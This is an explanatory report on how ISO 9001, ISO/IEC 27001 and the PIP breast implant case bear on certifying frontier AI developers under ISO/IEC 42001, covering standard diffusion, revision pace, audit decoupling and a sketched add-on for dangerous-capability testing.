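Governments were among the first to push for certification. According to *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002), the early demand came from energy, defence and telecommunications equipment, where the state was often the customer, the producer or both. As the European Community prepared its single market for 1992, it made ISO 9000 part of its system for checking products, and some of its directives required companies to have an approved quality system. In a 1991 survey, more than half of the large firms in five European countries required their suppliers to be certified.

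Certification was expensive. It took between nine months and more than two years, and in 1996 it cost the average firm about $187,000. It spread quickly anyway:

| Country | Certificates, September 1993 | Certificates, December 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 28,096 | 58,963 |
| United States | 2,059 | 24,987 |
| Germany | 1,534 | 24,055 |
| Japan | 434 | 8,613 |
| China | 35 | 8,245 |
| World | 46,571 | 271,847 |

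Britain's share of the world total fell from 60 per cent to 22 per cent in just over five years.

Guler and colleagues studied why some countries adopted the standard faster than others, using 468 country-years of data from 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. Their model compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries could not explain the results. It also controlled for population, wealth and the general upward trend.

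Trade had the largest effect. The researchers scored each country higher if it traded heavily with countries that already had many certificates, squaring each partner's share of trade so that close partners counted for more. A country that did half its trade with a partner holding 1,000 certificates, and the rest with countries holding none, would score 0.5² × 1,000, or 250. Their estimates imply that a 10 per cent higher score was associated with about 7 per cent more certificates the following year. A 10 per cent rise in government consumption as a share of the economy was associated with about 4.5 per cent more, and the same rise in foreign investment with about 3.6 per cent more. Countries also tended to keep up with others that traded in the same kinds of goods, but this effect was smaller.

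The number of technical articles that a country's residents published on quality and production, a rough measure of expertise, made no clear difference in the main model but did in two of the three alternative versions. The government effect is also somewhat uncertain, because it lost statistical significance in one alternative version and because government consumption includes a lot of spending unrelated to buying from certified suppliers. The effects of trade and foreign investment held up in all three alternative versions.

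Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, examined whether European firms got certified first and then asked their suppliers abroad to do the same. Once the standard had entered a country this way, firms there that didn't export to Europe would have adopted it too. This explanation required four conditions to hold, which Corbett tested with a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The answers were consistent with part of the spread having happened this way.

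Both studies suggest that a management-system standard can spread widely because important customers want it, whether or not it improves anyone's work. They offer less evidence on how a standard first gets adopted. Guler and colleagues' data begin when Britain already had tens of thousands of certificates, and Castka and Corbett note that little formal research covers the earliest period, when a few large firms or governments can have an outsized influence. ISO/IEC 42001 is in that period now, so a decision by a few cloud companies or purchasing departments could matter more than the same decision in 2035.

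### Six editions in 39 years

Some revisions changed what an auditor had to look for, while others mostly changed the wording.

| Edition | Years since the last one | Main changes to the text | What auditors had to examine differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | | Three standards: ISO 9001 for firms that design products, 9002 for those that only make them, 9003 for those that only inspect them | Whether the firm had written procedures and followed them |
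| 1994 | 7 | Clearer wording under the same 20 headings | Whether the firm tried to prevent problems as well as correct them |
| 2000 | 6 | One standard with a new structure and far fewer compulsory procedures | Whether the firm tracked customer satisfaction and kept improving |
| 2008 | 8 | Clarifications | Almost nothing new |
| 2015 | 7 | The structure shared with other management-system standards; no compulsory quality manual | How the firm dealt with risks, and what its top managers did |
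| 2026 | 11 | Clarifications and much more guidance | Whether managers promote a culture of quality and ethical behaviour |

Certificate holders had three years to switch to the 2000 edition, two for the 2008 edition and three for the 2015 edition, and they have three years for the current switch.

The 2015 edition shows why the two kinds of change need to be separated. A firm with a well-organised quality manual had to rearrange almost all of it, which took a lot of work but changed nothing on the factory floor. The new rules on risk could change what happened there. A bottling company that had never considered what it would do if its only supplier of caps went bankrupt now had to consider such risks, and an auditor could ask what it had decided.

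### The rewrite of 2000

The largest rewrite came in December 2000, when firms in 158 countries already held more than 400,000 certificates, so it is the best test of whether ISO can overhaul an established standard.

The 1994 edition suited factories better than service companies and required written procedures for most of its 20 headings. An auditor visiting a hotel might work through the headings, checking that it had procedures for inspecting deliveries, controlling documents and so on. The 2000 edition required only six written procedures, but organisations had to manage their work as a series of connected processes. The auditor could now follow one guest's booking from the first phone call to the final bill, ask how the hotel knew whether its guests were satisfied, and find out what it had changed as a result.

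Two-thirds of the firms that had switched to the new edition by the end of 2003 did so in that final year. ISO's annual surveys counted about 44,000 certificates to the new edition at the end of 2001, 167,000 at the end of 2002 and 500,000 at the end of December 2003, the month the old certificates expired.

But most of them did switch, and unlike the firms in the earlier switching example, they lost nothing by going first. The new edition of ISO 9001 had the same name as the old one, so buyers recognised it immediately. The old certificates also had an expiry date, so nobody could gain by staying with the old edition. A rival standard has neither a familiar name nor a deadline that forces firms to switch. The hard part of changing ISO 9001 is getting ISO's members to agree on a new text, because accreditation rules can then move everyone to it.

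The 2000 rewrite still let a hotel set its own quality objectives and didn't specify how clean a room had to be. Firms had a reason to welcome an edition that cut compulsory paperwork, but they would have had a reason to oppose one that required expensive new tests. The 2000 edition is therefore good evidence that ISO's members can reorganise a standard and make audits more useful, but much weaker evidence that they could agree to add a product test.

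### How carmakers added product tests

In 1994 Chrysler, Ford and General Motors published QS-9000, which combined the text of ISO 9001 with their own requirements. For example, a supplier had to submit sample parts, with measurements, for approval before it began mass production. Telecommunications companies later wrote a version for their industry, TL 9000. Castka and Corbett observe that these narrower standards could be more prescriptive because they didn't have to suit everyone.

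The carmakers bought most of the parts, so they could require the extra tests without getting ISO's members to change ISO 9001 or persuading suppliers that the tests were in the suppliers' interest. They also had a strong reason to care about the results, since a faulty brake would lose them money and customers.

### The edition of 2026

ISO (2026) announced the sixth edition on 16 September 2026, 11 years after the fifth. This is the longest gap between editions so far, partly because ISO's members reviewed the 2015 edition and confirmed it without changes in 2021. They later decided to revise it, and the draft went out for a 12-week ballot in August 2025 (DNV, *The draft ISO 9001:2026 has been released*, 2025). The final ballot closed on 9 July 2026 (Quality in Construction, *ISO 9001:2026 Revision*).

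The 2026 revision is modest. Although 81 experts took part, ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* describes mainly editorial improvements and clarifications, not the substantive advances many stakeholders had expected. DNV's *iso 9001 revision*, from a large certification body, calls the changes moderate and less extensive than those of 2015. ANSI sells copies of the standard, and DNV sells audits and training courses on the new edition. Both could profit from making the revision sound bigger, so their accounts of a modest revision are fairly credible.

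The most interesting addition makes top management responsible for promoting a culture of quality and ethical behaviour. An auditor could test this by asking a machine operator what would happen if she reported a cracked part an hour before the lorry was due to leave. If she said the part would be shipped anyway, the auditor would have learned something that no written policy would reveal. But an auditor short of time could accept a canteen poster about integrity as evidence, and the standard has no measure of culture that would rule this out.

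Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies that succeeded IAF, has set the timetable for the switch. Accreditation bodies must be ready by 31 March 2027 and must decide by 30 September 2027 whether each certification body is ready. From 31 March 2028, first-time certificates must use the new edition. The last certificates to the 2015 edition expire on 30 September 2029, 14 years after ISO published it.

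National editions take extra time. In November 2026, China was still revising its version, GB/T 19001, to match the new edition, according to the Yicai news report *新版质量管理体系国际标准正式发布*.

Editions of ISO 9001 have come just under eight years apart on average, which fits the earlier estimate of late 2031 for a second edition of ISO/IEC 42001. But ISO's members could confirm ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in 2028, as they did with ISO 9001 in 2021. An 11-year gap would push the second edition back to late 2034, and a three-year transition would then keep the 2023 text in use until 2037.

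### Whether certified firms do better

Certified firms often do better than similar firms without a certificate. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) matched firms that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that had not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies, and followed both groups. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

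Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch used a similar method to study publicly traded American manufacturers between 1987 and 1997. They matched certified firms with uncertified ones in the same industry and found that the certified firms had better financial results three years after certification. The size and timing of the gain depended on how they chose the comparison firms.

Researchers can match firms by size and industry but not easily by ambition, so some differences between the groups remain. A manager who expects to win export orders next year has a good reason to buy a certificate this year, and the firm's later growth might owe more to those orders than to its new procedures.

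Castka and Corbett conclude from the whole literature that ISO 9000 improves performance, but they describe this conclusion as "heavily qualified". Castka belongs to the ISO committee responsible for ISO 9001 and has worked as an ISO 9000 consultant, so he knows the subject well but isn't a neutral observer. The evidence is also incomplete for judging a standard meant to reduce danger, because profits, survival and pay benefit the firm and its staff, and a firm can improve all three without making its product safer for strangers.

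### A certificate as a signal

A certificate can also bring in business without improving the firm. Suppose buyers can't see which suppliers are well run, and a certificate would bring any supplier an extra $200,000 in profit before the cost of getting it. A well-run firm can get certified for $100,000 because it already does most of what the standard requires. A disorganised firm would have to spend $300,000. Only the well-run firm would profit from certification, so buyers are right to prefer certified suppliers even though the standard hasn't changed how either firm works.

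If certification becomes too easy, buyers can no longer use it to tell the two firms apart. For example, the disorganised firm would also get certified if a consultant sold it ready-made procedures that cut its certification cost to $150,000.

Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, looked for this kind of signal in 11 years of data on American factories. Factories grew faster after certification, and improvements in their operations did not explain the growth. The effect was stronger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers on their own, as one would expect if the certificate worked as a signal. Levine and Toffel's findings also fit this explanation, since a firm that wins more orders is more likely to survive and hire.

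If firms pay for a certificate mainly because buyers recognise it, they have little reason to push ISO for stricter requirements, unless so many disorganised firms get certified that buyers stop trusting the certificate.

### Certified firms that don't follow the standard

Critics have long accused certified firms of complying only for show, and the office cartoon Dilbert made ISO 9000 a running joke. A factory might, for example, fill in three months of missing inspection records the week before an audit, then return to its old habits once the auditor has left. Castka and Corbett report complaints that companies adopt the standard in a "ceremonial fashion" and that auditors care mainly about profit.

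Researchers call this decoupling, because the certificate no longer has much to do with the daily work. Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied it in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, using facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. They found that the quality of implementation affected environmental performance. Facilities that had implemented the standard properly did better than those that had implemented it poorly, although both held the same certificate.

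This also makes studies of certification harder to interpret. Suppose half of the certified factories follow ISO 14001 and reduce their pollution by 10 per cent, while the other half ignore it and reduce nothing. A study comparing certified factories with uncertified ones would find an average reduction of 5 per cent, which describes neither group. A government might promote the standard on the basis of that average, but it wouldn't tell a person living next to one of the factories whether that factory had reduced its pollution.

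Decoupling is easier when an audit relies heavily on records, because a firm can produce records without changing how it works. The move away from written procedures in 2000 should have helped, since an auditor who follows a booking through a hotel is harder to fool than one who reads a manual. But when Aravind and Christmann published their study, ISO 14001 was already in its 2004 edition, which had many of the same features, so better wording evidently isn't enough to prevent decoupling.

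### Which kind of lock-in this is

The history of ISO 9001 fits slow replacement best of the three senses of lock-in. ISO's members have changed the text five times, including one thorough rewrite, so it isn't frozen. But each change came 6 to 11 years after the previous version, and firms then had two or three years to act on it. No rival has displaced ISO 9001 in that time, but this doesn't prove a better standard lost, since nobody has clearly identified one.

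Some evidence also suggests that the text can change while practice stays the same. The 2008 edition added almost no requirements, and the 2026 edition may do the same. However, the studies of decoupling compare certified firms with each other, not the same firms before and after a revision. To show that a revision had changed only the paperwork, researchers would need to observe what firms did under both editions rather than count certificates.

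People who work with the standard could reasonably see the same record as a success. Hundreds of thousands of firms rewrote their procedures after 2000 and would not have wanted to do it again in 2003. A hotel's basic job changes little in a decade, so a stable standard saves it money and lets auditors and customers learn what to expect. When the old text suited service companies badly, ISO's members replaced it. On this reading, the minor revisions of 2008 and 2026 show that most users were satisfied, and the long gaps are sensible because changes are expensive.

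That is probably the better explanation of ISO 9001's slow pace, at least for hotels and bottling plants. But it depends on the work changing slowly and on customers noticing poor quality. A hotel guest who finds a dirty room can complain that evening and stay elsewhere next time, whatever edition of the standard the hotel follows. If a certified AI developer overlooks a dangerous capability, its customers may never notice, and the people at risk may not be its customers.

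## ISO/IEC 27001: new controls and add-on standards

ISO/IEC 27001, which sets requirements for managing information security, is the standard most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. Both have clauses that every certified organisation must follow, an annex of controls to choose from and a statement of applicability. Attackers have changed their methods many times since ISO/IEC 27001 was first published, so its history shows how quickly ISO's members update a management-system standard to cover new risks.

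### From 133 controls to 93

British officials and companies formed a working party in 1992 and produced BS 7799 in February 1995, according to O'Reilly's *ISO 27001*. It was only a code of practice, and firms could not at first get accredited certificates for following it. BSI later submitted to ISO a second part written for certification, which ISO published as ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. Humphries (2024), in *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards*, dates the start of accredited certification to about 1999.

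| Edition | Years since the last one | Controls in the annex | Main changes to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | | 133 | |
| 2013 | 8 | 114 | Some controls merged, some dropped and a few added |
| 2022 | 9 | 93 | 11 new controls, 24 made by merging old ones and 58 updated |

The total fell largely because the committee kept merging controls. In 2013, for example, it combined three controls on keeping and checking computer logs into one. The number of controls is therefore a poor measure of how much the standard covers.

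BSI's *Moving from ISO/IEC 27001:2005 to ISO/IEC 27001:2013* describes a more important change in how firms chose controls. They had previously selected them from the annex. From 2013 they worked out the necessary controls from their own risks and used the annex to check for omissions, as firms now do under ISO/IEC 42001.

In 2013 the committee also dropped a control on isolating sensitive systems, because isolating a system defeats the purpose of connecting it. BSI pointed out that a firm whose risks require a disconnected computer still needs one, whether or not the annex lists the control. The break-ins of 2026 showed that this applies to AI developers testing whether their models can break into other computers.

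### Sixteen years for the cloud

Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006. The 60-person firm that sells software for sorting job applications could then keep applicants' CVs on Amazon's machines instead of its own. ISO/IEC 27001 was revised in 2013 but had no control specifically for cloud services until October 2022, 16 years after Amazon began.

The 2022 edition also added a control on threat intelligence, which means collecting and analysing information about attackers. The sorting firm might learn that a gang was hiding malicious software in fake CVs. Threat intelligence has no clear starting date, but it was well known almost ten years before the control was added, by February 2013, when the security company Mandiant published a report tracing a long series of attacks to a Chinese military unit.

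The gap was slightly smaller than these delays suggest. EY's *What does the updated ISO 27002:2022 mean for you?* explains that the older list already covered the "new" topics, spread across several controls. A firm that assessed its risks properly in 2015 should have considered its cloud provider without a prompt from the annex. Even so, the certification body DNV called the revision "long overdue" in *New version of ISO/IEC 27002 released*.

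A new control may not create much new work either. According to ISACA's *A Guide to the Updated ISO/IEC 27002:2022 Standard, Part 1*, the threat intelligence control requires no documentation. An auditor could ask the sorting firm what it had learned about attackers that year and what it had changed as a result. The firm would have a good answer if it had started scanning CVs after a warning, but it might still pass if it had only subscribed to a security newsletter and never read it.

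### The switch that ended in October 2025

ISO published the new edition of ISO/IEC 27001 on 25 October 2022, and IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) gave certified firms three years to switch. From 30 April 2024, certification bodies had to use the new edition for all first certificates and renewals. The last certificates to the 2013 edition expired on 31 October 2025.

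The switch required little extra auditing. Auditors had to add at least half a day if they combined it with a recertification audit, and at least one day otherwise. They couldn't rely on documents alone and had to check whether the new controls a client had chosen were working. But a client that compared its controls with the new list and found nothing missing had little to do beyond updating its statement of applicability. IAF wrote that the impact on certified organisations "need not be significant".

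Few firms would object to half a day, so the switch, like the 2000 rewrite of ISO 9001, is weak evidence of how they would react to expensive new tests.

The rules for auditors changed even later. ISO aligned them with the new controls in 2024, and IAF gave certification bodies until 31 March 2026 to adopt the revised rules, five months after their last clients had to switch.

### Adding a standard instead of changing one

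ISO's members could also extend ISO/IEC 27001 to a particular subject without waiting for a new edition, by publishing a separate add-on standard.

| Add-on | Subject | First edition | Latest edition | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27018 | Personal data in public cloud services | 2014 | August 2025 | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 27017 | Security of cloud services | 2015 | July 2026 | Guidance |
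| ISO/IEC 27701 | Managing privacy | August 2019 | October 2025 | Requirements for certification |

The two cloud add-ons came eight and nine years after Amazon's service, about half the time it took to change the main standard. The privacy add-on came a little over a year after the European Union's data protection law took effect in May 2018.

An add-on standard can be short. *ISO/IEC 27017*, a guide on the specialist website ISO27001security, lists only four controls in the standard's latest edition beyond the 93 in the main list. One requires a cloud provider to keep its customers apart, so that another company renting space on the same machine can't open the sorting firm's CVs. Two cover how the provider and its customers divide responsibility, and the fourth covers unauthorised use of cloud services.

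Certification bodies have found ways to audit this guidance. AWS's *2024 ISO and CSA STAR certificates now available with two additional services* reports that a single surveillance audit in November 2024 covered ISO/IEC 27001, all three add-ons and several other standards. ISMS-AC (2026), Japan's accreditation body for information management systems, lists a cloud security scheme that began in 2016 and has its own criteria based on ISO/IEC 27017.

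AWS's certificates also show that add-ons can fall behind the standard they extend. They combined the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 with the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27017, which still followed the older list of controls. Work on a matching edition of ISO/IEC 27017 began in 2022. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 40th SC27 Plenary Oct2024* (2024) delayed its publication by nine months, citing additional technical work and the need to coordinate with the International Telecommunication Union, which publishes the same text. The new edition appeared 45 months after the new ISO/IEC 27001. At the same meeting, the committee abandoned plans to revise two other documents because too few experts supported the work.

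### Privacy becomes a standard of its own

Until 2025, a firm needed an ISO/IEC 27001 system to be certified to the privacy standard, ISO/IEC 27701. The edition of 14 October 2025 removed that condition. DNV expects this to open certification to more organisations (*Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released*). Existing certificate holders have until 31 October 2028 to switch to the new edition, according to UKAS's *Transition Arrangements for Privacy Information Management Systems* (2026). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27706, sets out what privacy auditors must know.

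BBB National Programs' *ISO 27701 Becomes a Standalone Standard* warns that firms without ISO/IEC 27001 may overlook important parts of risk management and supplier oversight, and recommends other privacy frameworks to fill the gaps. The concern is reasonable, since a firm can't keep records private without securing them. The new edition of ISO 27701 reduces this risk by including elements of the security standards.

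Nobody publishes a worldwide count of certificates for the three add-ons. For the main standard, ISO counted 44,486 certificates in 2020, and Global STD gives 47,291 for 2023 and 96,709 for 2024. The doubling probably reflects a change in reporting, as does the similar jump for ISO 9001. Under the 2019 edition of the privacy add-on, every certified firm also needed a security system, so privacy certificates were probably much rarer than certificates for the main standard.

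ISO can also publish add-ons without requiring changes to existing laws or contracts. Humphries reports that laws and regulations in many countries cite ISO/IEC 27001, and by 2024 the committee was preparing a document about how governments use the standard. None of those laws had to change when ISO published a cloud add-on. But a law that cites only the main standard doesn't require anyone to follow the add-on.

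### Whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches

There is little direct evidence on whether certified firms lose data less often than uncertified ones. Firms don't disclose every breach, and those that look for intruders more carefully will find more of them.

PECB, which sells training and certification, published an article titled *No ISO 27001 Certified Companies Among Largest Data Breaches 2014-2015*. The claim means little unless we know how many certified companies to expect on the list. If 2 per cent of large companies were certified and certification made no difference to their security, a list of 40 breached companies would still have a 45 per cent chance of including no certified ones (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45).

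A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches and identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the most relevant areas. It can't easily show whether certification prevents breaches, because its sample leaves out firms that had no breach. A certificate may also cover only one department, while attackers get in through another.

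Mirtsch et al. surveyed 125 certified German companies about their motives, the effects they noticed and the obstacles they met. The answers help explain why firms adopt the standard, but the survey included no uncertified companies for comparison, so it can't show that certification reduced breaches.

*The stock market impact of information security* (2019) examined share prices after 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications and found that they did worse than expected. Shares did better than expected after 145 awards under Cyber Essentials, a simpler British scheme. Other samples have shown gains after ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Share prices reflect what investors expect a certificate to do for profits, so they might fall because the programme looks expensive, even if it keeps intruders out.

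The evidence for security controls themselves is better. Firms often buy protection after an attack, which can make well-protected firms look more vulnerable than they are. After adjustment for this, Israeli survey data show fewer breaches among firms with more controls. A certificate should therefore help if it leads a firm to adopt controls it would otherwise have skipped, but not if the firm only improves its paperwork.

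### A frontier add-on, step by step

An add-on for frontier models could leave the text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. It might grow out of the American INCITS project or start as a new proposal to ISO's AI committee. On the model of the security add-ons, it would work roughly like this:

1. The committee writes extra guidance for the existing 38 controls. For the control on verification and validation, it could tell developers to test a version of the model without refusals and to report the statistical uncertainty.
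2. It adds controls for subjects the annex omits, such as outside testing and what to do when a model reaches a capability threshold.
3. Each developer compares its own controls with the longer list and updates its statement of applicability. Laxton, the invented developer that tested its model in an afternoon, would have to justify leaving out the outside testers.
4. A companion standard sets the skills that auditors need, as ISO/IEC 27706 does for privacy. It could require someone on the team to understand biology.
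5. Accreditation bodies check that certification bodies have those skills.
6. Auditors examine the extra controls during the developer's usual yearly audit, and the certificate names both standards.

Buyers and lawmakers could then ask for the add-on only where they needed it, so the sorting firm could ignore it. A frontier developer could adopt the add-on and keep its existing certificate, which avoids the problem of moving first.

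The committee would have to choose between requirements and guidance. Guidance would be easier to agree on, but Laxton could ignore its advice about refusals. The add-on could also fall behind the main standard. If a second edition of ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2031 and the add-on took as long to catch up as ISO/IEC 27017 did, the two would not match until September 2035.

### When another control isn't enough

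The cloud control on keeping customers separate from each other reduces a risk as soon as it works. An auditor can test it by asking someone to log in as one customer and try to open another's files. If the files open, the control has clearly failed.

A dangerous-capability evaluation can make a model safer only if the result can change what the developer does, and people disagree about which results should. Suppose Laxton adopted every control in the add-on, hired qualified biologists and gave them 100 failed experiments and a version of the model without refusals. If the model fixed 45 of the experiments, Laxton could release it without extra safeguards and keep its certificate, because its limit is 50 per cent.

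Security managers also decide how much risk to accept, but they get more feedback on those decisions than AI developers do. Attackers probe cloud services every day, and a provider that fails to protect its customers' data may lose their business. An AI developer might release several models with a dangerous capability before anyone misused one.

The add-on could require a stopping rule. Stern, the more careful of the two invented developers, would have to record before testing began which result would block a release and who had the authority to block it. An auditor could check the date on the rule and whether Stern obeyed it. But the committee would have to set the limit itself to stop Laxton from choosing 50 per cent. The security standards offer no precedent for that, because neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor its add-ons set a level of risk at which a cloud provider must shut down its service.

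## The PIP breast implants: a certified quality system and a dangerous product

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, held a certificate for its quality system throughout the nine years in which it filled most of its silicone breast implants with an unapproved gel. European law now requires the firms that audit breast implant makers to make occasional unannounced visits and to test some of the products, but neither was compulsory then.

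### Two kinds of gel

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991, and the company began selling silicone implants in April 2001. Its approval documents named a gel that the supplier NuSil made for breast implants. But Afssaps, the French regulator of health products, reported in the press release *Silicone filled breast implants manufactured by Poly Implant Prosthese (PIP)* (2010) that most of the implants made since 2001 contained a different gel.

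PIP mixed this gel itself from industrial silicone. Mas told inspectors that PIP had always used it in its ordinary smooth and textured implants, and had kept NuSil's gel for a few other models. According to Medical Xpress (2012), a former executive said that the cheaper gel went into 75 per cent of the implants and saved about €1 million a year.

The regulator, since renamed ANSM, estimates in *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013) that 30,000 women in France had PIP silicone implants when sales stopped in March 2010. By the end of 2012, 14,990 had had them removed. Implants had malfunctioned in 5,048 women, and 2,697 had suffered an adverse effect, usually inflammation; some women had both. The ruptures that doctors detected came after 6.3 years on average, whereas breast implants usually last more than ten. French and European experts found no link between the implants and cancer.

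No official worldwide count exists, but Medical Xpress' *German firm on trial over faulty French breast implants* (2013) gives an estimate of more than 400,000 women.

### What TÜV Rheinland examined

Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, a manufacturer of high-risk products chose and paid a notified body to assess it. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, which had to examine the design of the implants and audit the quality system meant to ensure PIP followed that design.

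TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). In those years it never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. An equivalent inspection of the bakery with allergic customers would cover the recipe and cleaning log, but the inspector wouldn't look at the flour invoices or send a loaf to a laboratory.

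The French authorities later published a detailed chronology, DGS and Afssaps' *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires* (DGS is the health ministry's public health directorate). It shows that TÜV Rheinland renewed PIP's quality certificate in December 2007 and audited the company again in February 2009 and January 2010. The last audit took place two months before French inspectors discovered the fraud.

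French officials inspected PIP in June 2001, found many discrepancies and accepted the company's explanations. They also tested some implants, and laboratory results summarised in 2003 showed only NuSil's gel. If 75 per cent of PIP's implants had contained PIP's own gel at the time, the chance that three implants chosen at random all contained NuSil's gel would have been less than 2 per cent (0.25³ ≈ 0.016). The samples may have come from the models that did use NuSil's gel, or PIP may have used less of its own gel in its first months of production.

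### How the fraud came to light

Surgeons reported 8 incidents with PIP implants to the French regulator in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. One surgeon emailed the regulator in November 2008, got no reply, and sent a registered letter 11 months later listing 13 implants that had failed. The regulator answered him in March 2010. Its analysts had noticed the increase in August 2009, but PIP's rupture rate still looked similar to its competitors'.

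In November 2009 the regulator received a tip-off with photographs of drums of raw material that had not come from NuSil. One label showed PIP's name and town. The regulator summoned the company, found inconsistencies in its answers and sent inspectors on 16 March 2010. PIP had five days' notice because the regulator's inspection department did not yet suspect fraud.

The inspectors discovered the fraud on the second day. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that the inspectors had noticed six discarded containers of industrial silicone. The regulator suspended sales on 29 March, and TÜV Rheinland withdrew all of PIP's certificates on 6 April.

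There had been other warnings, but nobody had all the evidence. The American regulator refused to approve PIP's implants in 2000, a signal that the French regulator missed, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. In 2006, 28 people filed claims in England over weak implant shells, but as far as the French authorities know, nobody told the British regulator. TÜV Rheinland didn't send its annual audit reports to the French regulator, and the directive didn't require it to.

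### The Schmitt judgment

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. After two German courts rejected her claim, the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required of an auditor.

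Under the directive, a notified body "may" pay unannounced visits and carry out tests during them. In February 2017 the EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to arrive unannounced, examine devices or read business records. But they had to be alert, and if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps to determine whether the certificate could remain valid.

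An auditor's duty to act on evidence is weak if the auditor has no duty to look for evidence. The surgeons' reports and the photographs went to the French regulator, not to TÜV Rheinland. An auditor that announces its visits and doesn't examine the company's accounts is unlikely to find such evidence itself.

The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when patients can claim compensation. Schmitt lost her case in Germany in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in November 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Some of the women were still seeking compensation more than 11 years after the discovery. Mas had received a four-year prison sentence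 for fraud in 2013 and died in 2019.

### Eleven years to a binding rule

In February 2012, the French authorities DGS and Afssaps recommended unannounced inspections, laboratory tests on samples, and comparisons of the raw materials a company buys with the products it makes (*Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company*, the English summary of their report).

The European Commission took up all three in a non-binding recommendation in September 2013, which it justified partly by differences in how notified bodies behaved. It asked these bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years, with two auditors, and to check a recently made product, preferably one taken from the production line.

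Comparing purchases with output doesn't require a laboratory. For example, a company that makes 50,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each needs 15 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 4 tonnes of the approved gel, it has to explain what is in the other implants.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made these checks law. Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, a longer interval than the voluntary rule allowed, and test product samples from the factory or the market. For the highest-risk devices, including breast implants, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities purchased with the number of finished devices.

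| Date | Step | Time since the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Inspectors find the unapproved gel | |
| September 2013 | The Commission recommends unannounced audits and sampling | 3½ years |
| April 2017 | The EU adopts the Medical Device Regulation | 7 years |
| May 2021 | Most of the Regulation starts to apply | 11 years 2 months |
| December 2027 | Extended deadline for the highest-risk devices with old certificates | 17 years 9 months |

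The Regulation entered into force in May 2017 and gave manufacturers three years to prepare. Lawmakers added a fourth year during the Covid-19 pandemic. Devices certified under the old directive could at first stay on sale until May 2024. In 2023 lawmakers moved that deadline to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if the manufacturer had applied for a new certificate in time. Notified bodies must keep monitoring these devices in the meantime.

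*Medical devices*, an article by the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes the repeated extensions to a shortage of capacity at the notified bodies. Frontier AI seems likely to face a similar shortage of qualified evaluators.

### The new checks may not last

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the rules. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), auditors would make routine visits less often, do more of their work remotely and arrive unannounced only when they had a specific reason ("for-cause"). Certificates, which now last up to five years, would generally have no expiry date, though periodic reviews and audits would continue, according to a UK government memorandum.

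MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, argues that this would concentrate qualified auditors on the checks that catch real risks. *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 press release from TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warns that inspectors would often find defects only after somebody became suspicious or got hurt. Both organizations' members have money at stake, since manufacturers pay for the audits and notified bodies earn fees from them. The press release lists the notified bodies' finances among its concerns.

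The European Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's text and made some changes. The proposal is not yet law.

The PIP case supports the testing companies on this point. A "for-cause" rule is close to the duty in the Schmitt judgment. Under such a rule, TÜV Rheinland could have kept announcing its visits to PIP at least until the number of ruptures rose in 2008, when PIP had already been selling the implants for seven years.

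### Which checks would have caught PIP

The PIP case shows that a company can pass process audits for years while selling a dangerous product. People study the case because it went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

The PIP case also doesn't show that product tests always work better than process audits. The French laboratory tests missed the fraud, while simply comparing invoices with output might have exposed it. But Mas reportedly told investigators that he had fooled inspectors with false business data, so an auditor might have needed NuSil's own sales figures, which PIP couldn't alter.

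The later reforms show that lawmakers can add product tests to a system based on quality audits without waiting for ISO to rewrite ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices. The EU required auditors by law to test samples, just as carmakers had demanded sample parts through their contracts. Lawmakers could do the same for AI developers and leave ISO/IEC 42001 as it is.

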